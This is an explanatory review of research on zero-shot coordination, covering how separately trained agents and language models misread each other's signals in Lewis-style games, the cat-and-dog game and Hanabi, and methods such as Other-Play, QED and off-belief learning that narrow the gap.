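Even the best translation between the runs' symbols that Chauhan and Bera could construct left at least 77% of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Translation should have closed the gap if the runs had learned the same code with different symbols. The symbols mixed information about the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle should steer, along with a little about distance and time. A translation table cannot align two codes that divide up the situations differently.

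In a harder task, agents often failed to develop a useful code even with their own partners. Two robot arms moved an object together, and only one could see the target. The pair succeeded 49% of the time without messages, 56% with four learned symbols, and 94% when the researchers programmed the sender to use four symbols with fixed meanings. Four symbols were therefore enough for the task.

When Chauhan and Bera instead started training with a receiver that already understood the programmed code, learned senders reached 86%. They conclude that the main difficulty is discovering a code, which requires a sender and a receiver to learn together. The size of this improvement is less certain because these agents also started with trained movement skills and had twice as much total training. Every experiment used the same family of learning algorithm.

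Agents can even fail to understand copies of themselves. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), messages raised the score by 0.288 when agents played with their training partners, but by only about 0.04 on average when they played with copies of themselves. In some runs with copies, messages slightly lowered the score. Each agent had learned to interpret its partner's signals, which had different meanings from its own.

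Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied how this affects agents that meet new partners. In their version of Lewis's game, the agents took turns as sender and receiver and always received equal rewards, but the sender never saw the receiver's action. Suppose Ann uses a signal for state 1 and Bob uses the same signal for state 2. If each learns to respond correctly to the other, they earn the full reward in both directions, although each would respond to their own signal with the wrong action.

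In the experiments, every group learned to coordinate perfectly, but some did so with such misunderstandings. Those groups could not learn to communicate reliably with new partners, even after thousands more rounds together. Kondylidis and colleagues found that shared meanings were sure to emerge only when at least three agents all interacted with one another. A third agent in the example would hear the same signal from Ann and Bob with two different meanings, so the misunderstanding would reduce the agents' reward during training.

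### Using costs and frequencies to agree on a code

Separately trained agents could agree on a code if something outside the channel determined which signal belongs to which meaning. Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) proposed two such clues in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*. A robot that communicates by moving uses more energy for some movements than for others, and it needs to express some intents more often than others. The code that uses the least energy overall pairs the lowest-energy movement with the most common intent, the next lowest with the next most common, and so on.

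One experiment used five intents and ten signals. The most common intent came up 44% of the time, so a receiver that always guessed it would score 0.44. Agents that had trained together scored 0.97 whether or not signals had a cost. Agents paired with partners they had not trained with scored 0.15 when signals were free and 0.58 when each signal had a different cost. Even with these costs, many runs had not found the lowest-cost code.

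In Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, the researchers added a harder task in which many signals cost the same. There was one signal with the lowest cost and four groups of four signals, with a different cost for each group. Their method, QED, works as follows:

1. It trains several sender–receiver pairs separately.
2. It searches for relabellings of signals that turn one pair's code into another's.
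3. It trains new pairs with Other-Play, using the relabellings it has found.
4. It repeats the search until pairs do as well with strangers as with their training partners.

| Training method | Different costs, training partners | Different costs, strangers | Some equal costs, training partners | Some equal costs, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best 10% of policies | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
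| Other-Play, symmetries supplied | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When every signal had a different cost, there was only one best code, so keeping only the best policies was enough for agents to coordinate with strangers. Most failures with strangers therefore came from agents that had settled on worse codes, though they did fairly well with their own partners. When some signals had the same cost, agents that did well in self-play still differed in the meanings they gave those signals. QED avoided this by learning to treat all four signals in an equal-cost group as one.

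QED needed both clues, signal costs and intent frequencies. When signals had no cost and intents were equally common, it scored 0.20 with independently trained partners, the 1/n predicted for five intents. When only the signal costs differed, the score was also 0.20, because the agents could rank the signals but not the intents. When only the intent frequencies differed, the score was 0.27, less than the 0.44 available from always guessing the most common intent.

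The method has worked only in this small game. In the 2020 study, Bullard and colleagues also trained simulated robot arms to express ten intents through movement. A new observer that learned by watching some of the arms correctly interpreted other arms 30% of the time, slightly less than the 34% it would have scored by always guessing the most common intent. When the researchers replaced each movement with the energy it used, the observer's success rose to 61%, which shows that the movements contained useful information the observer had not learned to extract.

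### Signals that resemble their meaning

Signals can also be easier for strangers to interpret if they look like what they represent. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, trained agents to communicate by drawing. The sender saw a picture and drew a few lines, and the receiver used the drawing to choose among ten pictures. The sender and receiver saw different examples of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten sevens, so the sender could not succeed by copying exact details.

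Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size on pictures of handwritten digits until agents within a group communicated successfully 95% of the time. Agents trained alone, as both sender and receiver, succeeded with agents from other groups only 22.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Agents from groups of 256 succeeded 89.8% of the time. On photographs of objects, when success within groups was 60%, success between groups rose from 15.7% for agents trained alone to 46.0% for groups of 64.

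In larger groups, agents could not rely on a single partner's habits, and their drawings came to resemble the pictures more closely. Agents whose drawings were closer to the pictures also did better with strangers. Having many agents on only one side, such as many senders with a single receiver, helped much less. The benefit of larger groups also depends on the channel, since abstract symbols like those in Lewis's game do not resemble what they stand for, which leaves separate groups no resemblance to discover.

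## Guessing what a signal means: the cat-and-dog game

Agents that have not agreed on what their signals mean can sometimes coordinate by giving up some reward to show each other the facts directly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) designed a small game in *Off-Belief Learning* to test whether agents recognise when this is worth doing. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) later gave the same game to language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

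### When a signal is worth the risk

Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of a wall. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and chooses one of four actions:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free
- leave the light off, which is also free
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5
- stop the game for a reward of 1

If Alice does not stop the game, Bob either guesses the animal or stops. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess loses 10, and stopping earns 0.5. Alice and Bob share all gains and losses.

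Two codes work equally well, since "on" can mean either cat or dog. A pair that shares a code earns 10. If Alice removes the wall, Bob names the animal he sees, and the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 without any code.

Suppose Alice signals, Bob guesses, and the two follow the same code with probability p. Their expected reward is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only when p is above 3/4. Strangers who pick their codes at random match half the time and earn 0 on average, less than Alice could get by stopping immediately.

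Bob needs less confidence than Alice. Once he receives a signal, guessing is better than stopping if p is above 0.525. When p is 0.6, for example, Bob should guess if Alice signals, but Alice should remove the wall instead of signaling.

Signalling could be worthwhile if one code were very common. Two agents chosen at random match more than 3/4 of the time only when over about 85% of all agents use the same code. If Alice knows which code is more common, she can use it herself, and then only 3/4 of Bobs need to use it too.

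Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play and then paired each Alice with every Bob. About half the pairings earned 10 and the other half lost 10.

### Off-belief learning

Bob cannot work out what the light means without assuming something about how Alice chose it. In self-play, he learns from his training partner's behavior, which differs between training runs. Off-belief learning sets this assumption in advance by using two policies. The first, π₀, is fixed and is usually chosen to be a policy that picks every action at random. The agent interprets all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them. The second, π₁, is the policy in training, and the agent assumes that everyone will follow it from now on.

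Let τ be the full history of the game, including facts hidden from the agent, and let τⁱ be the part of it that agent i has observed. The agent's belief is

B(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀)

This is the probability of each full history, given the agent's observations, if everyone had followed π₀ so far. The value of an action a is then

Q(a | τⁱ) = Σ B(τ | τⁱ) [R(τ, a) + V(τ, a)]

The sum runs over the possible histories, R is the immediate reward, and V is the expected later reward if everyone follows π₁ after this action. Like the learners in the penalty game, the agent picks actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), using a low temperature T.

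We can solve the cat-and-dog game by working backwards:

1. Suppose Bob sees the light on. A random Alice turns it on a quarter of the time whichever animal she sees, so the probability of a cat is (½ × ¼)/(½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼) = ½. A guess is worth 0 on average, so Bob stops for 0.5. He does the same if the light is off.
2. Suppose Alice has removed the wall. Bob can see the animal, so he doesn't need to know why she did it. He names it and earns 10.
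3. Alice expects Bob to act in this way. Using the light is worth 0.5, stopping is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 5, so she removes the wall.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has a single solution for any given π₀ and any T above zero, so separate training runs should produce the same policy. The proof works backwards, since the value of each action depends only on later choices, which are already determined. Equally good actions get equal probability, so ties don't create additional solutions. In the experiment, the agents removed the wall and earned 5 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

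Hu and colleagues call this an optimal grounded policy, because it relies only on what the environment reveals. A grounded agent can still communicate by showing its partner something, as Alice does when she removes the wall. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls such a policy an important starting point for agents that meet strangers, since wrong assumptions about a partner can make coordination fail.

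The method depends on treating the past and the future differently. At the first level of level-k reasoning, Alice would expect Bob to act at random after she removed the wall. His three options would earn an average of (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3, or about 0.17. Subtracting the 5 points for removing the wall leaves about −4.83, so Alice would end the game for 1 point instead. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained this way ended the game at the first level and switched directly to arbitrary codes at higher levels.

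Other-Play would also lead Alice to remove the wall if someone supplied the symmetry that swaps cats and dogs, whereas off-belief learning does not need a list of symmetries.

In larger games, a program cannot list every possible history, so Hu and colleagues train a neural network to predict the hidden facts as if everyone had followed π₀. While training the agent, the program repeatedly samples hidden facts from this network, simulates the partner's next move under π₁, and updates the agent's values with the simulated rewards. In Hanabi, agents trained this way in different runs scored almost as well together as with their training partners.

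### Higher levels and their limits

A grounded agent ignores useful evidence when a partner's choice depends on what the partner knows. We can use some of that evidence by repeating the method with the trained level-1 policy as the new π₀. The resulting level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way.

To see what this adds, suppose we change the game so that Alice cannot stop it and removing the wall lowers the reward by 12 instead of 5 when the animal is a cat. A level-1 Alice removes the wall for a dog, which earns 5. For a cat, removing it would earn −2, so she uses the light and Bob stops the game, which earns 0.5. A level-2 Bob who sees the wall still standing infers that the animal is a cat, because a level-1 Alice would have removed it for a dog. He guesses cat and earns 10. This raises the average reward from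 2.75 to 7.5 without the agents having to agree on what the light means.

In the original game, a second level should change nothing, because a level-1 Alice treats cats and dogs alike and the light still carries no information. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, different runs began to diverge at higher levels. The researchers explain that some situations occur so rarely that their estimates are noisy, and that each level amplifies the noise. They suggest raising the temperature as one remedy.

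The proof that off-belief learning has a single solution also requires that agents take turns. In the button game, where both agents press at once, off-belief learning is identical to self-play and can settle on either button. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in an artificial order, without letting the second player see the first player's move.

This makes the solution unique but not necessarily good. In the button game, the second player would assume that the first had pressed at random, find both buttons equally good, and press each half the time, so the pair would earn 1/2 on average. In the lever game, neither player would choose the odd lever, for the same reason as in level-k reasoning, so they would match only one time in nine.

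Off-belief learning has another limitation when agents play together repeatedly. Suppose Alice and Bob play ten rounds, and Bob learns the correct answer after each one. Bob could stop in the first round, note how Alice had set the light, and guess correctly in the other nine, for a total of 90.5. If Bob were trained with off-belief learning, he would treat each new signal as random however consistent Alice had been, so the pair would remove the wall every time and earn 50. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often form conventions during a game and that their method does not capture this.

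### Language models as strangers

Language models can reason about a game from its description without training on that game. Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent that work this way. A text agent receives the description, its role and the events so far, and chooses one action at a time. A code agent receives the description and writes a program for both roles before play begins. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that they would face independently developed partners and should aim for high scores with them.

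The study used nine small games, each meant to isolate one coordination problem.

| Game | What the agents must do |
|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Deal with a signal that has no agreed meaning |
| Ad hoc conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, in which a code can form during play |
| Permuted signals | Do the same when Alice cannot see which signal her button shows Bob |
| Tiny Hanabi | Use an action to reveal a hidden card, where a single code is best |
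| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | Do the same with two equally good codes |
| Narrow tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one agent in the middle |
| Brittle bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it too long |
| Permuted levers | Match on one of five levers over ten rounds, with different numbering for each agent |
| Matrix game | Choose one of many equally good cells in a table, without discussion |

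In the cat-and-dog game, text agents based on different models scored well below the safe reward of 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and saw a cat. It wrote that neither code was inherently better and considered removing the wall, but turned on the light, reasoning that "on" usually maps to the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed dog without considering whether to stop. The pair lost 10.

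Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same situation to find out how it usually plays. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw. Bob can't learn anything about the animal from that signal, so he earns 0 on average if he guesses. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with a copy of itself, which is within statistical error of 0. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time and averaged 4.50 with a copy of itself.

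Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean a cat, so it could coordinate with a copy of itself but not with other models. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, followed the off-belief learning strategy, removing the wall as Alice and stopping as Bob when they received only a signal.

The same kind of failure occurred in a small version of Hanabi, a game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that covered one playable card and one useless one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would hint only at playable cards, so it played the useless card and the game ended with a score of 0.

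### Changing the words or the partner

The payoffs don't depend on the names of the signals or the language of the instructions, so neither should affect how an agent plays. Hayler and colleagues tested this by replacing "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", and separately by translating the whole description into German.

With coloured lights, GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had played the original game well, removed it less often. Qwen3-14B stopped the game more often instead, and did so even more in the German version. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini played badly in every version. Good play in the original wording was therefore weak evidence that a model had understood the game.

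In another test, each agent was told that its partner was an identical copy of the same model. This could have helped the pair earn 10, because a model with a stable idea of the natural code could expect its copy to share it. Knowing this could also justify removing the wall less often, since copies are more likely than strangers to share a code.

But the agents' signals did not carry the necessary information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall around 50% of the time, down from more than 95%. As Bob, these two models guessed more often instead of stopping.

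Hayler and colleagues suggest two causes for the failures in this game. An agent may reason poorly about how its partner will interpret a signal, or it may fail to notice that it and its partner share no convention. The researchers believe both causes contribute but say their tests do not separate them.

Hayler and colleagues also observed a strong reluctance to pay the cost of 5, which may explain why Gemini 3 Pro used the code in one game despite recognising that it was arbitrary. These explanations rely partly on what the models wrote about their own choices. In the open-weight models the researchers checked, the hidden reasoning closely matched the stated reasons, which they take as evidence that the stated reasons are faithful. However, the match does not prove that either text describes what determined the action.

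### Capability and reasoning effort

More capable models did not reliably coordinate better. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did much worse than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned before acting. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. They report that longer reasoning made the model more likely to invent a convention and assume its partner would follow it. They describe the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 each have a standard error of about 1, which is too large to show a trend.

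Newer models generally improved with more effort. The table shows how often each removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Removing the reasoning step also led Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think to choose much worse actions, even though both were among the best players when they could reason first. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on whether the model uses it to discover that both codes are equally plausible or to find an argument for one of them.

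### Programs written for both roles

A code agent can write the same convention into both halves of its program, which gives it an advantage with its own partner similar to the one training provides. Hayler and colleagues tested whether the programs also worked with others. They paired programs written separately by the same model, and programs written by different models. The five models were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives the average scores and, for games where agents could secure a reward without a convention, the size of that reward.

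| Game | Own partner | Same model, separate programs | Different models | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Ad hoc conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Permuted signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Brittle bridge | −185 | −86 | −147 | – |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | – |
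| Permuted levers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | – |
| Matrix game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | – |

The cat-and-dog score of −0.5 between different models is close to the 0 expected if both codes were arbitrary. Many programs chose a code by putting the words in order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Even agents that both used alphabetical order could disagree if they read the game in different languages, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

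Programs written by the same model could coordinate with each other and still fail with programs from other models. Separate GPT-5.2 programs averaged 9.5 with each other but −3.0 with other models' programs. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern, with averages of 10.0 and −1.6. Claude Opus 4.5 programs averaged −7.5 even with each other. Each same-model average comes from only three pairs.

The narrow tunnel produced a similar conflict over roles. A GPT-5.2 program gave priority to the agent heading right, while a Claude Opus 4.5 program made that agent wait. Hayler and colleagues compare this game to a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that each hesitated to let the other through a narrow gap.

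In the permuted-levers game, however, programs did better with separate programs than with their own partners. If both agents switch to the lever the other just pulled, they swap levers and miss again. One needs to switch while the other stays, and two different programs are more likely to do this by accident. Claude Opus 4.5 programs averaged 2.3 with their own partners but 9.2 with separate Claude programs.

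Hayler and colleagues found that code agents relied more on brittle conventions than text agents did. They treat this as a qualitative impression because the tests of the two kinds of agent are not directly comparable.

### When labels help and when they compete with payoffs

Labels helped most when the payoffs left two equally good options. Symmetric Tiny Hanabi has two codes worth 10 and a safe choice worth 8. Almost all the programs linked action A to card 1 and action C to card 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. They averaged 9.5 across different models, whereas methods that ignore labels score 8 with the safe choice.

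The original Tiny Hanabi has only one code worth 10, and it reverses the alphabetical order by linking A to card 2 and C to card 1. Some programs chose this code for its payoff, while others matched letters to cards in alphabetical order and accepted a lower reward. Programs from different models averaged 6.5, less than the safe choice would have earned.

Hayler and colleagues designed two games to study this competition directly. In the semantic selection game, one lever gives the highest reward, 1.01, while another has a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. In the semantic convention game, a code that links A to 1, B to 2 and so on gives a reward of 1, and a less obvious code gives 1.01. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the labels in three of six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the higher reward in all the games.

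Neither choice is a mistake in itself. In the convention game, an agent should follow the labels if it thinks its partner will do so with probability above 1.01/2.01, or just over half. The extra 0.01 is tiny compared with the loss from a mismatch, so it is useful mainly for singling out one option. The agents failed to coordinate because some treated the payoff as the focal point and others the labels.

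*Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) introduced the hint-guess game, which tests whether agents can use the meaning of labels as people do. Each player holds cards with two features, such as a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one card from their own hand. The obvious hint is a card identical to the target. If the hinter holds a card identical to one of the guesser's but shows a different one, the guesser can infer that the matching card is not the target.

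Text agents matched the human average of 75% correct guesses. Hayler and colleagues also tested four models on specific scenarios. In the three simpler types of scenario, the models always gave the hint a person would give. They did so 94% of the time when the hint required two kinds of inference at once.

Code agents did poorly because they replaced these natural meanings with elaborate schemes, such as sorting both hands and matching cards by position. Text agents occasionally did the same. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed 1C to point to an identical card in Grok 4.1 Fast's hand. Grok reasoned that 1C was second in Claude's sorted hand and chose the second card in its own, 2A.

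Reading the rules can also help agents avoid getting stuck, as in the climbing game, where both must change their behaviour at once to do better. In a game called trampoline–tiger, Alice should jump only if Bob's lever would release a trampoline instead of a tiger, and Bob should pull it only if she jumps. Agents trained with MAPPO or QMIX, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, usually learn to do nothing. Several language models found the best joint policy by reasoning about both roles together.

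### Shared written principles

Other-Play lets designers agree on a training method without agreeing on a particular policy. Hayler and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for language models, a "coordination-friendly definition", which is a short set of general principles that independent developers agree to include in their agents' instructions.

Under their handwritten version, an agent must reject any action that relies on a signalling code with an equally good alternative, or on an arbitrary role assignment that two identical players could reverse. This comes close to describing the mistake in the cat-and-dog game, so success there is unsurprising, and the other games are a stronger test. The table shows how often text agents failed when paired with a copy of themselves, with and without the principles.

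| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ad hoc conventions | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Permuted signals | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
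| Permuted levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |

Failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But a failure means a reward at or below a threshold, and some of the improvement came from agents giving up the chance of a higher reward. In the ad hoc conventions game, the threshold is 49.5 and the safe strategy earns 50. With the principles, both models played safe in every round, so their average scores fell to 50, from 95.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 82.7 for GPT-5.2. Off-belief learning would have the same weakness.

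On the brittle bridge, the principles made Grok 4.1 Fast fail more often but less severely. The agents could get stuck, each waiting for the other to go first, instead of collapsing the bridge. A collapse loses 1,000 points, so the average score rose from −150 to −16. Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to false confidence in a convention. That is reasonable for the bridge, but in the ad hoc conventions game the agents gave up a lot of reward to avoid failures that were already fairly rare.

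Code agents gained less. In the cat-and-dog game, the average score between programs from different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5. In the semantic selection game, the principles led programs to choose the lever worth 1.01, although no principle covers how to choose between labels and payoffs. The effects in other games were small or mixed. In symmetric Tiny Hanabi, where the shared alphabetical code had worked well, the score between programs from different models fell from 9.5 to 7.1.

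Examples of successful coordination were less effective than stated principles. Hayler and colleagues gave four models worked examples from three other games, including one whose payoffs were close to those of cat and dog. Averaged over all 16 pairings of models, the cat-and-dog score was 3.3 without help and 4.3 with the examples. With the principles, every pairing scored exactly 5. Each pairing played only five games, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain.

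The researchers also used language models to search for better principles. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the wording, and the researchers tested each version on the cat-and-dog and brittle-bridge games, using programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast. Another model checked these programs and revised any that did not follow the proposed principles. After 20 rounds, the search produced a single sentence advising agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have.

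This sentence improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play as a text agent more than the handwritten version did. It also modestly raised scores when code agents based on different models played together, but not when separate programs from the same model did. In the small version of Hanabi, neither set of principles improved the text agents' scores.

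## Hanabi: high scores with training partners, low scores with others

In the cat-and-dog game, separately trained agents can lose because they disagree about what a single light means. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players choose between signals on almost every turn, so agents from different training runs have many more ways to misunderstand each other.

### The rules

Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each in order from 1 to 5. The team scores one point for each card it places, so the maximum score is 25, although some shuffles make that impossible. Players see one another's cards but not their own.

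On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and identifies every matching card in another player's hand, for example "your first and fourth cards are 1s". Each hint uses a token from a small supply, and players regain tokens by discarding. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and usually scores zero if it loses all three.

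Hints are too scarce for players to tell each other the colour and number of every card. To score well, they have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

### How a hint gains a second meaning

Early in training, one agent might happen to hint "blue" slightly more often when its partner's first card is useless. The partner then gets more reward by discarding its first card after that hint, and the first agent gets more by using the hint this way. The shared reward reinforces both habits until "blue" works as an instruction to discard the first card, whichever cards are blue. The rules treat all colours alike, so another training run can just as easily give the same hint a different meaning.

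In a 2020 study, Hu and colleagues found that one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". They identified these meanings by recording how agents responded to each hint over 1,000 games.

### The 2020 experiment

Hu and colleagues started with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a form of deep Q-learning that at the time had the best results of any reinforcement learning method in Hanabi. They trained agents with SAD alone, with SAD plus Other-Play, with SAD plus an auxiliary task, and with all three. Other-Play shuffled the card colours separately for each agent. The auxiliary task required the network to also predict whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

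The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using three random seeds for each of four network shapes. The networks had one or two ordinary layers before two layers with memory, with or without a shortcut around the memory layers. Every pairing of agents trained by the same method played 10,000 games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
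| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have no reason to prefer one method over another.

The auxiliary task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, although it was not designed to help agents that had not trained together coordinate. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal and on predictions they are confident about. Whether a card is playable is a fact about the game, so agents from every run learn to predict the same thing.

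The last column shows how much a single agent can affect the average. Each agent takes part in 22 of the 132 pairings between different agents, so we can calculate the worst agent's average. With the auxiliary task alone, the worst agent averaged about half a point with the others, while the other eleven averaged 21.09 among themselves. When Other-Play was added, even the worst agent averaged about 20. Excluding the worst agent in each group reduces the gain from adding Other-Play from 4.4 points to 1.4. Twelve agents are too few to tell how often such an outlier would appear.

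Agents trained with SAD and Other-Play coordinated almost perfectly if they had the simplest networks, but less well if their networks were more complicated. Other-Play shuffles the colours during training, which prevents only codes that treat the colours differently. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't change that code. The two-round lever game has the same problem.

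### Off-belief learning and K-level reasoning

Off-belief learning, in which agents interpret past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them, nearly closed the gap. In 2021, Hu and colleagues reported the following scores for three-player Hanabi.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

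Level-1 agents interpret hints only literally. As a result, they scored over three points lower than Other-Play agents with their own training partners, but three points higher with unfamiliar partners. By level 4, the agents had recovered most of the loss, and their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners remained close.

K-level reasoning, in which each level learns to respond to the one below, did much worse at first. In the 2020 experiments, its cross-play score was 6.87 at level 9 and 2.05 at level 10. The researchers also trained two groups of four agents, pairing agents at random within each group. Agents from different groups averaged about 20. But the groups used colour hints in incompatible ways, and they scored well together only because they seldom gave them.

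*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports much better results from training all the levels at the same time instead of one after another. The table compares the paper's level-5 agents.

| Result for level-5 agents | Levels trained in turn | Levels trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the level-4 agent from the same run | 22.77 | 23.47 |
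| Score with level-4 agents from other runs | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Games in which they lost all lives, same run | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Games in which they lost all lives, other runs | 19.8% | 0.6% |
| Score with level-5 agents from other runs | 17.17 | 22.14 |

When the levels train in turn, the level-4 agent no longer changes, so the level-5 agent can learn to rely on its habits. When they train together, the level-4 agent starts out close to random and keeps changing, so its actions reveal less about its cards and intentions. The level-5 agent then has to rely more on the literal content of hints. Cui and colleagues also trained an agent to respond to all the levels at once, which raised the cross-play score to 23.29. Off-belief learning reached 23.76 in the same comparison.

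Even when Cui and colleagues trained the levels one after another, their level-5 agents scored 17.17 with partners they had not trained with. Level-5 agents in the 2020 experiments scored 6.14, so the earlier failure was partly due to how the researchers had implemented the method.

### How much of the gap comes from one training setting?

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, nearly closed the gap by changing one number in a standard algorithm. The algorithm, independent PPO, adjusts each agent's policy directly and adds a bonus for keeping its choices random:

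bonus = −α Σ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum is the policy's entropy with its sign reversed. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so a larger α keeps the agents' choices closer to random during training. During testing, the agents always took their most probable action.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
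|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher α was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. For two players, Forkel and colleagues chose 0.05 because it had worked best in an earlier comparison. They then trained new agents so that lucky runs would not inflate the result. The score of 24.45 is slightly higher than the 24.30 they got with their own version of off-belief learning.

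A small common-payoff game from the same paper shows why randomness can help.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents settle on A or B and earn 2 with their training partners. If half the runs settle on A and half on B, agents paired with partners from other runs average 0, although they could earn 1 by choosing C. Against a partner that acts at random, A and B each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 and C earns 1. A large enough α keeps the partner close to random, so C remains the best choice and the agents in every run learn to choose it. In this game, that happened once α passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

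The same effect can reduce reward. In the climbing game, agents that stayed close to random would prefer C and earn 5 instead of 11.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite value of α above which training ends at the same joint policy wherever it starts, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes that agents store a separate set of probabilities for every situation and follow the exact direction of improvement. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to the noisy steps of ordinary training. They withdrew that part after finding a mistake, though they still believe the extension holds.

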